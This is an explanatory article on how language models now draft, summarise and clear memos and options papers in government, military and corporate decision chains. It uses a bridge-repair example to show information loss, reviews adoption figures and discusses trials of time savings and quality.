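# AI-written memos, summaries and options papers in government, military and corporate decisions

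## What is staff work, and how does it shape a decision?

Staff work is the research, drafting and summarising that subordinates do so that a senior person can decide. Ministries, armed forces and large companies all rely on it because their leaders face far more questions than they can study themselves. A minister may settle a dozen matters in a day without seeing the underlying evidence on any of them, relying instead on papers that one person drafted, another shortened and several others approved. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of that drafting and shortening.

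The papers come in a few standard forms. A memo presents a matter to someone, usually with a request for something such as a decision or money. A summary, which many offices call a brief, condenses a longer document for a reader who will not read the original. An options paper sets out a few possible decisions with their merits, and usually a recommendation. Each paper goes through clearance, which means one level approves it before it goes up to the next. The levels between the first author and the person who decides make up the decision chain.

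Clearance can involve formal objections as well as initials in a margin. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an officer who had worked in the office of the Army's Chief of Staff describes how disputed papers were handled. The Army's personnel chief would send up a paper that reported what the Chief of Engineers wanted and added that he "nonconcurred", the Army's word for a formal objection. An officer in the Chief of Staff's office reviewed the paper and advised the Chief of Staff to sign, refuse or call both sides in. That office also put a blue-bordered cover memo on top of the file, so the Chief of Staff first read about the dispute in the words of someone who was not a party to it.

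### A bridge, from engineer to minister

In an invented example, an engineer inspects a road bridge's bearings, the pads between deck and piers that let the deck move as it warms, cools and carries traffic. In a forty-page report, the engineer concludes that the bearings "may fail within five years if heavy traffic continues". A section head summarises the report in two pages, writing that the bearings are "at risk of failure within five years". A director turns the two pages into three options: ban heavy lorries from the bridge, replace the bearings next year, or inspect them again in two years. The director recommends replacement. The minister reads a single page stating that the bearings "will probably fail within five years", and ticks the recommendation.

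Nobody in this chain has lied, but "may" has become "will probably", and the mention of heavy traffic is gone. That mention was the reason to think a lorry ban might deal with the cause of the trouble. Without it, the ban is still on the minister's list but looks like a stopgap.

### Completed staff work

The best-known account of what a chain of staff should deliver is *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, which Lerch (1942) drafted for the Provost Marshal General, the head of the US Army's military police. The authorship is not quite certain, because a copy on a naval blog, *Completed Staff Work*, records a rival attribution to a Canadian brigadier, G.E.R. Smith, in 1943. Soldiers and civilians have been copying the doctrine since the 1940s.

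Under the doctrine, a staff officer studies a problem and brings the chief a solution complete enough that the chief only has to approve or disapprove it. The officer may consult other staff about the details but must not consult the chief, however difficult the details are. The officer writes and rewrites until one proposed action remains, "the best one of all you have considered". Ideally, the chief then receives a single document ready to sign, without commentary, and asks for an explanation only if he wants one. Lerch ended by asking officers whether, in the chief's place, they would sign the paper and stake their professional reputation on it.

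Lerch wrote that the doctrine spares a busy chief half-baked ideas and voluminous memoranda. It also shifts much of the decision to the officer, because the chief never sees the alternatives the officer weighed and dropped, and adopts the officer's views "by simply signing his name". Lerch acknowledged this, and counted it as a benefit that an officer with "a real idea to sell" would more easily find a market. An options paper gives some of the choice back by offering three actions where Lerch wanted one, though the director still chooses which three to include.

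### Why the drafter has power

In *Organizations* (1993, first published in 1958), March and Simon called what happened to the engineer's "may" uncertainty absorption, the passing on of conclusions without the evidence and doubts behind them. Each level draws an inference from what it receives and sends only that inference up. The section head had the engineer's measurements, but the director had only the section head's sentence. A reader higher up may distrust that sentence but can't check it without sending for the forty pages. In practice, whoever drew the inference has settled the facts for everyone above. Some of this is unavoidable, since a minister who received all the evidence on every matter would be no better off than one who received none. The idea came from the factories and offices of the 1950s, but Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues found in *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations*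 that the book's concepts still resonate with scholars.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a superior would let a subordinate shape a decision. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what gets decided. A minister always has formal authority and can overrule anybody. But a minister who knows little about the alternatives may well pick a worse one by overruling, so approving whatever the subordinate proposes is rational and need not be a sign of laziness.

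Their model is simple enough to run on the bridge. The minister learns the merits of all the options with probability *E*, and the director does so with probability *e*. Each can raise that probability by working harder, at a cost. An informed minister picks the option that suits the minister best, worth *B*. If only the director is informed, the minister accepts the director's favourite, which is worth αB to the minister on average. Here α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The minister can therefore expect

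*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, less the cost of the minister's own effort.

Suppose that the minister properly studies one matter in ten (*E* = 0.1), the director is informed on eight in ten (*e* = 0.8), and α is 0.6. The minister's own choice prevails in 10% of cases and the director's in 72%, while 18% lapse. The minister signs everything and, before counting effort, gets about 53% of the benefit that full knowledge would have brought.

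Ministers don't read more partly because they lack time, and Aghion and Tirole list both overload and urgency among the things that give subordinates real authority. They also give a reason that concerns the director's incentives. A director's reward for studying a matter is the chance of getting a favoured option through, which exists only where the minister has not studied the matter too. If the minister reads everything closely, directors will therefore find out less. Ministers have to give up some control to get initiative from below, and in the model even the best-designed organisation is overloaded.

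The subordinate, here a director, also chooses which findings to report to the minister. Let β be the share of the benefit the director keeps when the minister chooses, and *e* the share of matters on which the director is informed. Helping the minister investigate benefits the director only if β is greater than *e*. A director who is informed on eight matters in ten, but would keep only half the benefit if the minister chose, does better to leave the minister uninformed.

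This picture is simplified because people in it learn everything or nothing, whereas a minister who has read one page knows a little, and some of that may be wrong. Formal authority also remains useful to a superior who is uninformed. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the options would do the superior real harm, the superior can withhold approval until the subordinate produces checkable evidence that rules it out. A minister does this by refusing to sign until someone shows why a lorry ban would not be enough.

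### Which options, and in what order

A director who wants the bearings replaced can steer a minister to that choice without arguing for it at length, by listing it between closing the bridge altogether and doing nothing. Both alternatives are real and the director can describe them fairly, but few ministers would choose either. The director leaves out the lorry ban, which might have competed with replacement.

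The order of the options matters too, at least for a reader in a hurry. March and Simon's book is also a standard reference on satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. If the minister reads this way and would accept either the ban or the replacement, they will choose whichever comes first on the page.

When several people decide together, order can settle the outcome even if all of them read every word. Suppose that three ministers rank the director's original options like this:

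| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Lorry ban | Replacement | Reinspection |
| Finance | Reinspection | Lorry ban | Replacement |
| Regions | Replacement | Reinspection | Lorry ban |

The three voters choose between two options, then vote between the winner and the remaining option. The ban beats replacement by two votes to one, replacement beats reinspection, and reinspection beats the ban. If the first vote is between the ban and replacement, the ban wins and then loses to reinspection. Starting with a different pair changes the result, because the option held back for the final vote always wins. Whoever writes the agenda can therefore choose the outcome, or determine it by accident.

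### What people lose on the way up

All of this predates language models, and so does distortion. In a chapter of *A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (Huber, 1986), Huber and Richard Daft reviewed what researchers then knew about messages inside organisations. They distinguished summarising, which shortens a message and preserves its meaning, from modification, which changes the meaning. They found very little research on successful summarising and plenty on modification, and suggested that this might be because success is less interesting to read about. People changed messages when they were overloaded, when the content clashed with what they already believed, when they wanted to spare a superior who was already under pressure, and when the truth reflected badly on them.

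The review repeats a story from Vietnam in 1967 about an order that changed as it was passed down. Division headquarters told a brigade that hamlets must on no occasion be burned. The brigade told its battalion to burn none unless it was absolutely convinced that Viet Cong were inside. The battalion told the company to burn the hamlet if it thought any Viet Cong were there, and the company commander ordered his troops to burn it. This is only one anecdote, and a suspiciously neat one, but each step is a small and recognisable rewording.

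*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports experiments in which people listened to a one-minute economic forecast and were paid to pass it on faithfully in a voice message. The forecasts varied in whether they predicted a rise or a fall and in how reliable they sounded. Other participants then heard either the original or the relayed version and reported what they believed. Relaying destroyed 34% of the information about what the forecast predicted and 91% of that about how reliable it was. It made shaky forecasts sound more reliable and well-founded ones less so.

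When the researchers asked them afterwards, the relayers remembered how reliable the forecast had sounded, and they rated that information as no less important than the prediction. It did not come to mind while they were talking. An on-screen reminder to pass on both the prediction and its reliability removed the gap entirely. But these were online participants speaking from memory, and a section head can turn back to the engineer's report, so written staff work may well lose less of this information.

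A summary can still lose a great deal. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and possessed biological weapons, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a US commission's later inquiry. A 2014 study by RAND, an American research institute, quoted by Graeber and his co-authors, found that several qualifiers disappeared when the estimate became an executive summary, and that people treated its conclusions as more and more definite as the draft went up the chain. The CIA then released an unclassified version a week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the classified and unclassified texts and lists the intelligence community's misrepresentation of its own findings among the causes of the error over Iraq's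 weapons.

A fair assessment therefore compares a language model with people doing the same job under the same pressure. A model that drops "if heavy traffic continues" from the minister's page has made the page worse only if the section head would have kept that condition.

### Where a language model can enter the chain

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions. When someone gives it the engineer's forty pages and asks for a one-page version, it returns a fluent page within seconds. Its fluency is no guide to its accuracy, because the same process produces true and false sentences. Many current systems can also search files and carry out long, multi-step tasks with little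 supervision.

Such a program can enter the chain at four places: drafting, shortening, merging comments, and answering the senior reader's questions. In drafting, the section head supplies notes and the model writes a first version. That version frames the problem and, in an options paper, may determine which options are considered. Shortening a text involves uncertainty absorption whether a person or a model does it, and how much a model loses at this step has to be measured.

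The work of merging comments is easy to overlook. During clearance, the finance ministry, the lawyers and the regional office all send back changes to the bridge paper, and someone has to combine them into one text. If finance objects outright to paying for new bearings, that person can report the objection or soften it into a phrase about "managing costs", and so decides whether the minister learns of the disagreement.

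The last place differs from the others because the minister questions the AI model directly, bypassing the chain. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this makes it easier for the superior to become informed. If the minister in the earlier calculation came to understand half of all matters instead of a tenth, the return would rise from 53% to 74% of *B*, provided that the director kept working as hard as before, which their model gives some reason to doubt. Much also depends on which documents the AI model can access. If it has the engineer's report, a minister who asks why the bearings might fail can learn about the heavy traffic, but the one-page summary alone contains no record of it.

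## How much staff work do language models write now?

A figure for AI use in an office may count the people with access to a language model, the people who use one regularly, or the papers containing model-written text that reach decision-makers. Most published figures measure access or use, because licences and logins are easy to count. They are a weak guide to how many such papers there are, because a licence may go unused and a regular user may only want translations and meeting notes.

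### The Telegraph's count

The *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, used Pangram, a program that estimates from style and phrasing whether a model wrote a text, to check 260 policy documents that Britain's central ministries had published over four months. Infox.ru's *Telegraph* (2026), a Russian news item about the results, gives the overall share as 7%, counting both what AI generated outright and what people prepared with its help. The share reached 85% in one document that the Ministry of Defence issued in November, and exceeded 70% in some from the foreign and environment ministries.

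The Russian wording doesn't make clear whether the 7% is a share of the documents, which would be about 18 of them, or a share of the text. Either way, the use looks concentrated in a few documents. If all the documents were equally long, 23 that were 80% model-written would account for the whole 7% of the text, and people would have written the others themselves.

The count may be too high or too low, since detectors misjudge some texts, especially ones that a person has reworked. It also covers only published documents. Submissions, the papers British ministers use to make decisions, normally stay confidential, and officials may use models more or less freely for these than for published documents. Detectors also miss help that doesn't affect the wording. If the director in the bridge example asked a model which three options to offer and wrote them up unaided, Pangram would find nothing,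 although the model had done the most influential part of the job.

The UK Ministry of Defence has no central count of AI use to compare with the 85%. In April 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether defence officials had used AI in the past year to help draft policy or legislation. The Ministry of Defence (2026) replied that they may use approved tools for both and remain responsible for the result, but did not say whether they had. In November, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported, based on a freedom-of-information request, that the ministry does not track such use centrally and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce.

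### The tools in British ministries

Redbox, the best-known of the British government's own AI tools, no longer exists in its original form. It worked on documents that the user supplied, and the public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) lists summaries, redrafts and translations among its uses. In early 2025, *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, from the London think tank the Institute for Government, reported that Redbox had more than 1,000 users across DSIT and the Cabinet Office. The paper also described a demonstration in which Redbox analysed a document on the electricity grid's problems and summarised a regulator's ideas for fixing them, which is very close to writing the first draft of an options paper.

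The government's AI team retired Redbox in December 2025. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), the responsible minister later said that more modern and widely available platforms had overtaken several of the closed tools. The closure therefore doesn't show that officials lost interest. Work continues on Consult, which sorts public responses to government consultations.

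The Department for Business and Trade kept its own version of Redbox going. It had adopted the code because, according to the DBT record, its staff could use public chatbots but could not give them classified information. By the time the original Redbox closed, the department had rebuilt so much of its version that it renamed it DBT Assist. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, describe a function called Submissions Checker, which tests the clarity and evidence of a submission before it goes to the minister. A policy adviser told them it acted as "an independent pair of eyes" and saved time because fewer papers came back for correction.

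Here a model does some of the clearance work, which is separate from writing. Dennen and Chernbumroong also mention officials who put AI-generated summaries into ministerial submissions, and stress that the official's name is on the result. So in at least one ministry the designers expect a model's text to reach ministers, though they don't give a number.

The model most officials can reach most easily is probably a commercial one. In late 2024 the Government Digital Service tried Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its Office programs, with 20,000 officials (Hill, 2026, *Why we need a Scaling State*). That figure counts everyone given access, whether or not they used it. Microsoft bundled Copilot into the government's existing subscriptions for roughly 6% more, according to Bowie (2026) in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*. A senior official who had run AI programmes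 in several departments told Bowie that many colleagues use ChatGPT on their own phones, which no ministry's licence count would include.

### What officials report about themselves

Surveys record some of this unofficial use. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports the results of the government's annual questionnaire to its whole civil service. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, by the FDA, a trade union for senior civil servants, draws on the union's own survey, and Hill reports one by the think tank Re:State. The surveys' results differ partly because they measured different things.

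| Source | Who answered | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunton | 343,961 civil servants | AI saves them at least an hour a week | 27% |
| Hill | 1,265 civil servants | They use AI in their work | 30% |
| FDA | Managers in a survey of more than 2,000 members | They have used AI personally | 63% |

The union's 63% includes people who tried a model once, so it may be much higher than the share who use one regularly. In an older Hoover Institution survey of public-sector employees, one in four had used generative AI for work, but only one in six used it weekly. The 27% is a better sign of regular use, although it leaves out regular users who save less than an hour and relies on people's own estimates of the time they save, which a later section discusses.

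None of the three separates out the people who write advice. Only 6.9% of British civil servants belong to the policy profession, according to the Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), while 54% work in operational delivery, for example in prisons, benefit offices and passport control. An average over all civil servants therefore mostly describes operational staff. The departmental figures are more useful. At least half of the staff at the Treasury and at the Department for Business and Trade reported saving an hour a week, as did 57% at DSIT, against 22% at the tax and benefits departments. This suggests that regular use among those who draft for ministers was probably closer to a half than a quarter in autumn 2025.

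It is less clear what they use AI for. Among the FDA's members who had encountered AI at work, 75% mentioned document and information processing and 55% mentioned writing and communication support. Bowie reports that nine in ten of the managers who had used AI described only basic administrative tasks, and calls this far from transformative. But basic tasks can be important to a decision. Summarising forty pages in two is routine office work, yet in the bridge case that step left the minister without the reason for a lorry ban.

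Re:State also found that 59% of the officials who used AI, or about 18% of everyone it surveyed, at least sometimes used tools their department had not supplied. Hill writes that the first chief AI officer of Britain's tax authority has admitted being unable to track what the department was using. Hill's article introduces a paper, supported by the consultancy Accenture, that argues for faster adoption, but this admission comes from the government's side and fits what the defence ministry disclosed.

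### The Pentagon's platform

The US Department of Defense has many more users on its platform, GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models through a secure system. The platform opened in December 2025 with 80,000 users and had 1.5 million by the following June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). At the end of August the department added a military version of ChatGPT to the platform, which until then had relied on Google's Gemini. Three million military and civilian workers were to have access to ChatGPT and to Grok, another chatbot (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

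In September a senior official said that more than two million people had used GenAI.mil in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That would be about two thirds of those with access. The same week, Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, put the number of heaviest users at about half a million, which is at most a quarter of the weekly total.

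Constantin described the 1.5 million in June as daily users, but the number probably counts everyone who had ever used the platform. A few weeks later, Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, gave a total only slightly higher and did not call it daily. The weekly counts also don't separate a colonel drafting a briefing from a clerk rewording an email.

Some of the output certainly goes to decision-makers. In June, Pentagon officials spoke publicly of using GenAI.mil to write reports for Congress, which sets the department's budget and relies on such reports to oversee it. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". This evidence comes from the officials responsible, but they did not say how many reports the models helped write, or how much of the text they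 wrote.

The platform's rules also limit which documents staff can give a model. The department cleared its version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information, according to *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026). That label covers sensitive but unclassified material, which includes much ordinary staff work on matters such as personnel and purchasing, but not secret war plans.

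### Other governments, and companies

Elsewhere the figures mostly describe what governments have bought. Abu Dhabi has Copilot licences for 35,000 civil servants, according to Telecompaper's *Abu Dhabi government rolls out Copilot to 35,000 civil servants*. The US federal purchasing agency negotiated ChatGPT and Claude for every agency at a dollar a year, Hill notes, so price is no longer much of an obstacle. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counts 41 US agencies that reported AI projects in 2025, nine of them for the first time. A project might be a drafting assistant or a program that reads satellite images, so the count is a poor measure of memo writing.

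Descriptions of tasks show more about how language models are used than licence totals do. Singapore's government has Pair Chat, which helps officials write emails, do research and generate ideas. A companion tool, Ideathon, lets them adjust how creative the answers are. The New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF) lets its personnel use Copilot Chat with documents classified up to RESTRICTED. According to NZDF's *OIA 2025 5581 AI tools*, they must check whatever it produces and declare its use in documents and briefings. The declaration rule implies that commanders expect some briefings to contain a model's work.

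Company figures also measure how many people use AI more than how much staff work it writes. In a Gallup survey of American workers, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Artificial Intelligence Use Has Doubled in Two Years* (2025), 19% used AI at least a few times a week, up from 11% in 2023. The share was 27% in white-collar jobs and highest, at 33%, among people who manage other managers. The senior readers of corporate staff work were therefore more likely to use AI regularly than the employees who write most of it. The survey did not cover what goes into board papers, and by late 2026 it was well over a year old.

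Company leaders have made larger claims about particular documents. David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, said in early 2025 that AI could do 95% of the drafting of an S-1, the long filing a company makes before listing its shares in the United States. McKinsey built a model called Lilli to gather and synthesise information for its consultants, who write papers that other companies' boards use to make decisions. The Institute for Government collected both examples, but the firms themselves are the source for them. Solomon was also describing what AI can do, and people at a bank may still write much of the filing.

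### Ministers who ask for themselves

Ministers new to a subject used to depend on officials for a first account of it. Now they can also ask a model, which the Institute for Government says disrupts the way officials manage what ministers know. The Institute sees a benefit, because better-informed ministers can challenge their officials more constructively. It also sees a risk that ministers will pick up superficial talking points on any topic and become too attached to them. That would make good advice harder to give and weaken the minister's private office, the small staff that decides which papers the minister should see first.

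In the bridge example, a minister who asks a chatbot why bearings fail may learn that heavy lorries wear them out, and then ask the director why the paper doesn't offer a lorry ban. That question could restore an option that was lost along the chain. The minister may instead read that bearings usually last for decades, and believe that over an engineer who has measured the bearings on this bridge. The Institute notes that models tend to give standard answers and lack officials' inside knowledge of how a particular service really works.

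The Institute thinks officials should respond by supplying knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how hospital staff get round a target. But it acknowledges that junior officials have usually learned a subject by gathering and summarising the evidence on it, work that models now take over. It suggests reserving some of these tasks for juniors while departments try out other ways of training them.

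The People Survey covers civil servants, so it can't show how many ministers consult a model, and ministers have little reason to volunteer the information. In November 2026, photographs in the Mail on Sunday led Downing Street to confirm that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a speech by the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The government said that nobody had used the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026). If that is true, a detector could not have revealed the aide's use of ChatGPT from the text of the speech.

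## Do AI drafts save time, and are they good enough?

The best-known estimate of the time that AI saves British officials is 26 minutes a day. It comes from a trial that gave Copilot to 20,000 of them in late 2024, described in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Near the end of the three-month trial, 7,115 users chose a range for the time they thought Copilot saved them each day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the answers. They had no comparison group and relied entirely on what users told them.

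Saving 26 minutes a day adds up to 13 working days a year. The UK government's press release *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* called this "nearly 2 working weeks", but it is more than two and a half. The error may come from mistaking working days for calendar days. The headline also left out that the savings were the users' own estimates.

Users reported saving the most time, 24 minutes, when drafting documents. But policy teams had trouble with nuance and with sources with contrasting opinions, and an options paper usually depends on both.

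### Reported savings and observed work

The Department for Business and Trade took part in that trial and also evaluated Copilot separately in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In November 2024, 300 of these people kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task they did with Copilot took and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

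On these figures, drafting a report or briefing with Copilot saved 1.5 hours each time. The analysts then corrected the figures by counting the time spent on a task as a loss if the official had not used Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. The saving on drafting fell only slightly, to 1.3 hours, but the saving on summarising research halved, from 1.6 hours to 0.8, and on editing documents it fell from 1.7 to 0.4. This correction may be too strict, since a summary that nobody would otherwise have written can still be useful.

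The department also watched 11 officials do set tasks, five of them without Copilot. A second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
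| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Only two or three people did each task in each group, so one slow person could account for much of a difference. Still, the people who summarised reports with Copilot were faster and more accurate than those who worked alone, and summarising is a large part of staff work. The Excel result contradicts the diaries, whose writers believed that Copilot saved them 0.6 hours on each piece of data analysis. The people observed took longer with Copilot and did worse. The department nevertheless concluded that bias had little effect on the time savings reported in the diaries.

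The two kinds of evidence may disagree for ordinary reasons. Diarists have to guess how long a job would have taken without Copilot, and those who like the tool or hope to keep their licence may overestimate. Slides may take less time because they are worse, which looks like a gain if one measures only time. Saved time also doesn't always lead to more output. Some of the department's officials used it for strategic work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk. The department found no robust evidence of higher productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in those who had it.

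A newer evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), has a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without a licence about eight routine tasks, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. The licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, so the two groups differed from the start. The estimate was 10 to 12 minutes before the analysts adjusted for interest in AI, reasoning that enthusiasts may spend longer on some tasks anyway. But they asked users about their earlier interest well into the trial, when months of using Copilot may have affected their answers.

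The 19-minute figure is also an average across the eight tasks, for which the estimates range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching. By these estimates, someone who did all eight would save 155 minutes a day, yet only 30% of users reported saving more than an hour. The survey answers are probably too rough to support a figure as exact as 19. A few users also said that checking the output had cancelled out the time saved, and one thought it would have been better to do the job manually from the start.

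The Australian National University's *The future of Generative AI in policy work* also reports officials' opinions, in this case how senior public servants in 22 agencies perceived the technology's strengths and weaknesses. Such a study can show where officials distrust a tool, but not whether their papers got better.

All the British trials used the Copilot of 2024 and early 2025. Models have improved greatly since then, so officials could probably get better results now than the marks in the table show. But a new trial would have the same weaknesses as the old ones if it relied on users' estimates of time.

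### Briefing notes, letters and expert opinions

*The End of the Policy Analyst?* (Safaei and Longo, 2024) describes an early experiment in which two panels of retired senior public servants judged briefing notes. People wrote some of the notes, a language model wrote others, and the rest were model drafts that people edited. Only one panel knew that a model was involved. The model's unedited notes were not useful enough, though the judges' comments suggested that such drafts might supplement an analyst's work.

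That result is dated because it came from early models. Safaei and Longo expected quality to improve as models became more capable and gained access to more of a government's earlier briefings. A later test, *Sci2Pol* (2025), uses 85 scientific papers, each paired with a policy brief written by experts. It still lists weak context and invented content among the models' failures, along with problems of readability and tone.

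A trial at New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment shows how much earlier papers can help. Templer and Jackson, in *Assessing the use of CoPilot to enhance Ministerial processes*, report that seven people used Copilot to draft replies to letters addressed to ministers. Four of them had supporting material, such as earlier replies and policy documents, and three did not. Experts and managers marked the drafts out of 30 for accuracy, tone, completeness and three other qualities. The individual marks give these averages:

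| Type of letter | With supporting material | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 28.3 | 18.0 |
| Moderate | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| Difficult | 24.3 | 23.3 |

Every simple or moderate reply drafted by people with supporting material was ready to sign. The material helped a lot with simple letters, where an earlier reply often contains the answer, and very little with difficult ones, which need new thinking or careful handling. With only seven drafters, though, one person can shift an average by several points. The results also include no replies written without Copilot, so they don't show whether the ministry's usual letters are better or worse. Templer and Jackson put the time saving at four to ten times, but call that figure anecdotal. Their interviews suggested that Copilot was good at writing in a sympathetic tone and less good at writing refusals.

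Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee judges the impact assessments in which departments set out what a new regulation would cost and achieve. This is harder than writing letters, most of which restate a settled policy. In a blog post on its own use of AI, the committee wrote that the tools produce acceptable first drafts of routine documents and keep to its house style, but could not find the critical weaknesses in an assessment (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2025). Staff had written a long standard instruction for drafting opinions, but if they made it too critical the AI flagged everything as a problem, and if they made it too lenient the AI missed real gaps. The post is a year old and gives one office's impression, without scores.

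The committee was considering training a model on its archive of past opinions, but did not know whether that would improve the analysis or only teach the system to "reproduce house style more convincingly". The doubt is reasonable. Much of the wording is repeated from one opinion to the next, but the reasoning depends on the particular assessment, so a model could learn how the committee phrases an objection without learning when to make one.

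The committee could test whether the model has learned more than style by keeping some old assessments out of the training material and checking whether the model finds the same flaws as the committee's experts did. A model that had learned only the style would raise well-phrased objections to the wrong things, and someone who read the opinion without the assessment would have trouble noticing the error.

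### Randomised trials in companies

The best measurements of time spent come from companies, where Microsoft could record what workers did in its programs instead of asking them. Microsoft sells Copilot, and its researchers worked on both main studies. In each study, the workers who got Copilot first were chosen at random, so enthusiasm for AI cannot explain the difference between the groups.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) covered more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Those who used Copilot finished documents 12% faster and spent half an hour less a week reading email. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) followed more than 7,000 workers at 66 firms for six months and found larger effects on email. People who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email. The average reduction for everyone with access, including those who rarely used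 Copilot, was 1.3 hours.

Time in meetings did not change significantly. The researchers explain that workers can change how they handle their own email, but need other people's agreement to change a meeting. Clearance is much more like a meeting than like email. A section head may finish the bridge paper by Tuesday instead of Thursday, but if the lawyers clear papers on Fridays, the minister will get it no sooner.

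We can learn little about quality from these measurements, which record when someone finished a document but not whether it was any good. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* also found that workers with access to Copilot created modestly more documents and read their colleagues' documents more often. If the same happens in a ministry, ministers may receive more papers without having more time to read them.

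### Work that moves to the reader

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the real thinking to whoever receives it. The word comes from BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab, which together surveyed 1,150 American desk workers in September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions*, 40% had received some in the past month, and each case took about two hours to sort out. BetterUp sells coaching and offers its own services as part of the remedy, so it gains if employers think the problem is large. Fortune (2025) reports that 18% of workslop went up from subordinates to their managers, as staff work does, and 16% came down from managers or people above them.

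*Workslop*, a representative survey of 962 American desk workers, found much the same. Of those surveyed, 38% had received such work and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it, and 52.7% admitted sending some. Averaged over all the workers, the loss is about 1.3 hours a month, or less than four minutes per working day. That is far less than the savings officials report, though both numbers are guesses and come from different countries and jobs. These figures don't show that AI wastes more time than it saves, but the lost time often falls on people other than those who save time.

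It is also unclear how much of this is new. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) points out that employees wrote poorly constructed memos well before AI. A count of bad AI-generated work doesn't show how much bad human work it replaced. Recipients may also be wrong about what AI wrote.

De Fine Licht (2026) argues in *AI Workslop* that the same text could come from someone who made no effort or from an overloaded employee who worked hard on it, so a paper with little substance doesn't prove that its author was lazy. A model can now produce the usual outward signs of competent work, such as fluency, structure and the right terminology, with almost no effort from the user. Readers can no longer rely on bad writing to identify a weak paper and have to check the content.

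In a decision chain, several people may do that checking. Suppose the section head drafts the bridge paper with Copilot and saves 78 minutes (the Department for Business and Trade's figure of 1.3 hours). A director, a lawyer and a finance official must all clear the paper. They can't be sure that the section head took every claim from the engineer's report, so each spends an extra 30 minutes checking. That adds 90 minutes, 12 more than the draft saved. The ministry would break even if each reviewer spent 26 extra minutes, or about 17 if a reviewer's time costs 1.5 times as much as the section head's.

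The result depends on how the office organises the checking. If the director checks the claims once and records this for the other two, the extra work falls to 30 minutes and the ministry gains 48 minutes. Reviewers may even save time if the draft is clearer than the section head's usual prose. None of the trials above reports how long reviewers spent, so they don't show which case is typical.

Some workers say AI has shifted their effort from producing work to checking it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, a survey of 1,534 Microsoft employees by Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), one respondent who gets a lot of help from AI wrote that "the bottleneck has shifted from generating to verifying". De Fine Licht cites research on software developers who complain that code has become easy to produce but laborious to review.

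The New Zealand project recommends this kind of shift. Correspondence teams would draft replies with Copilot, and subject experts would only check and approve them. Fewer people would handle each letter. But the ministry's staff worried that analysts would lose a key opportunity to learn. An expert who has never drafted on a subject may also be slower to notice what is wrong with someone else's draft.

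### A good memo as evidence of thought

A clear memo used to be fairly good evidence that its author had thought the matter through. Someone who understands bridge bearings can explain them in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't will struggle for days and may still get confused. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, because people who lack the quality the reader is looking for find it harder to produce.

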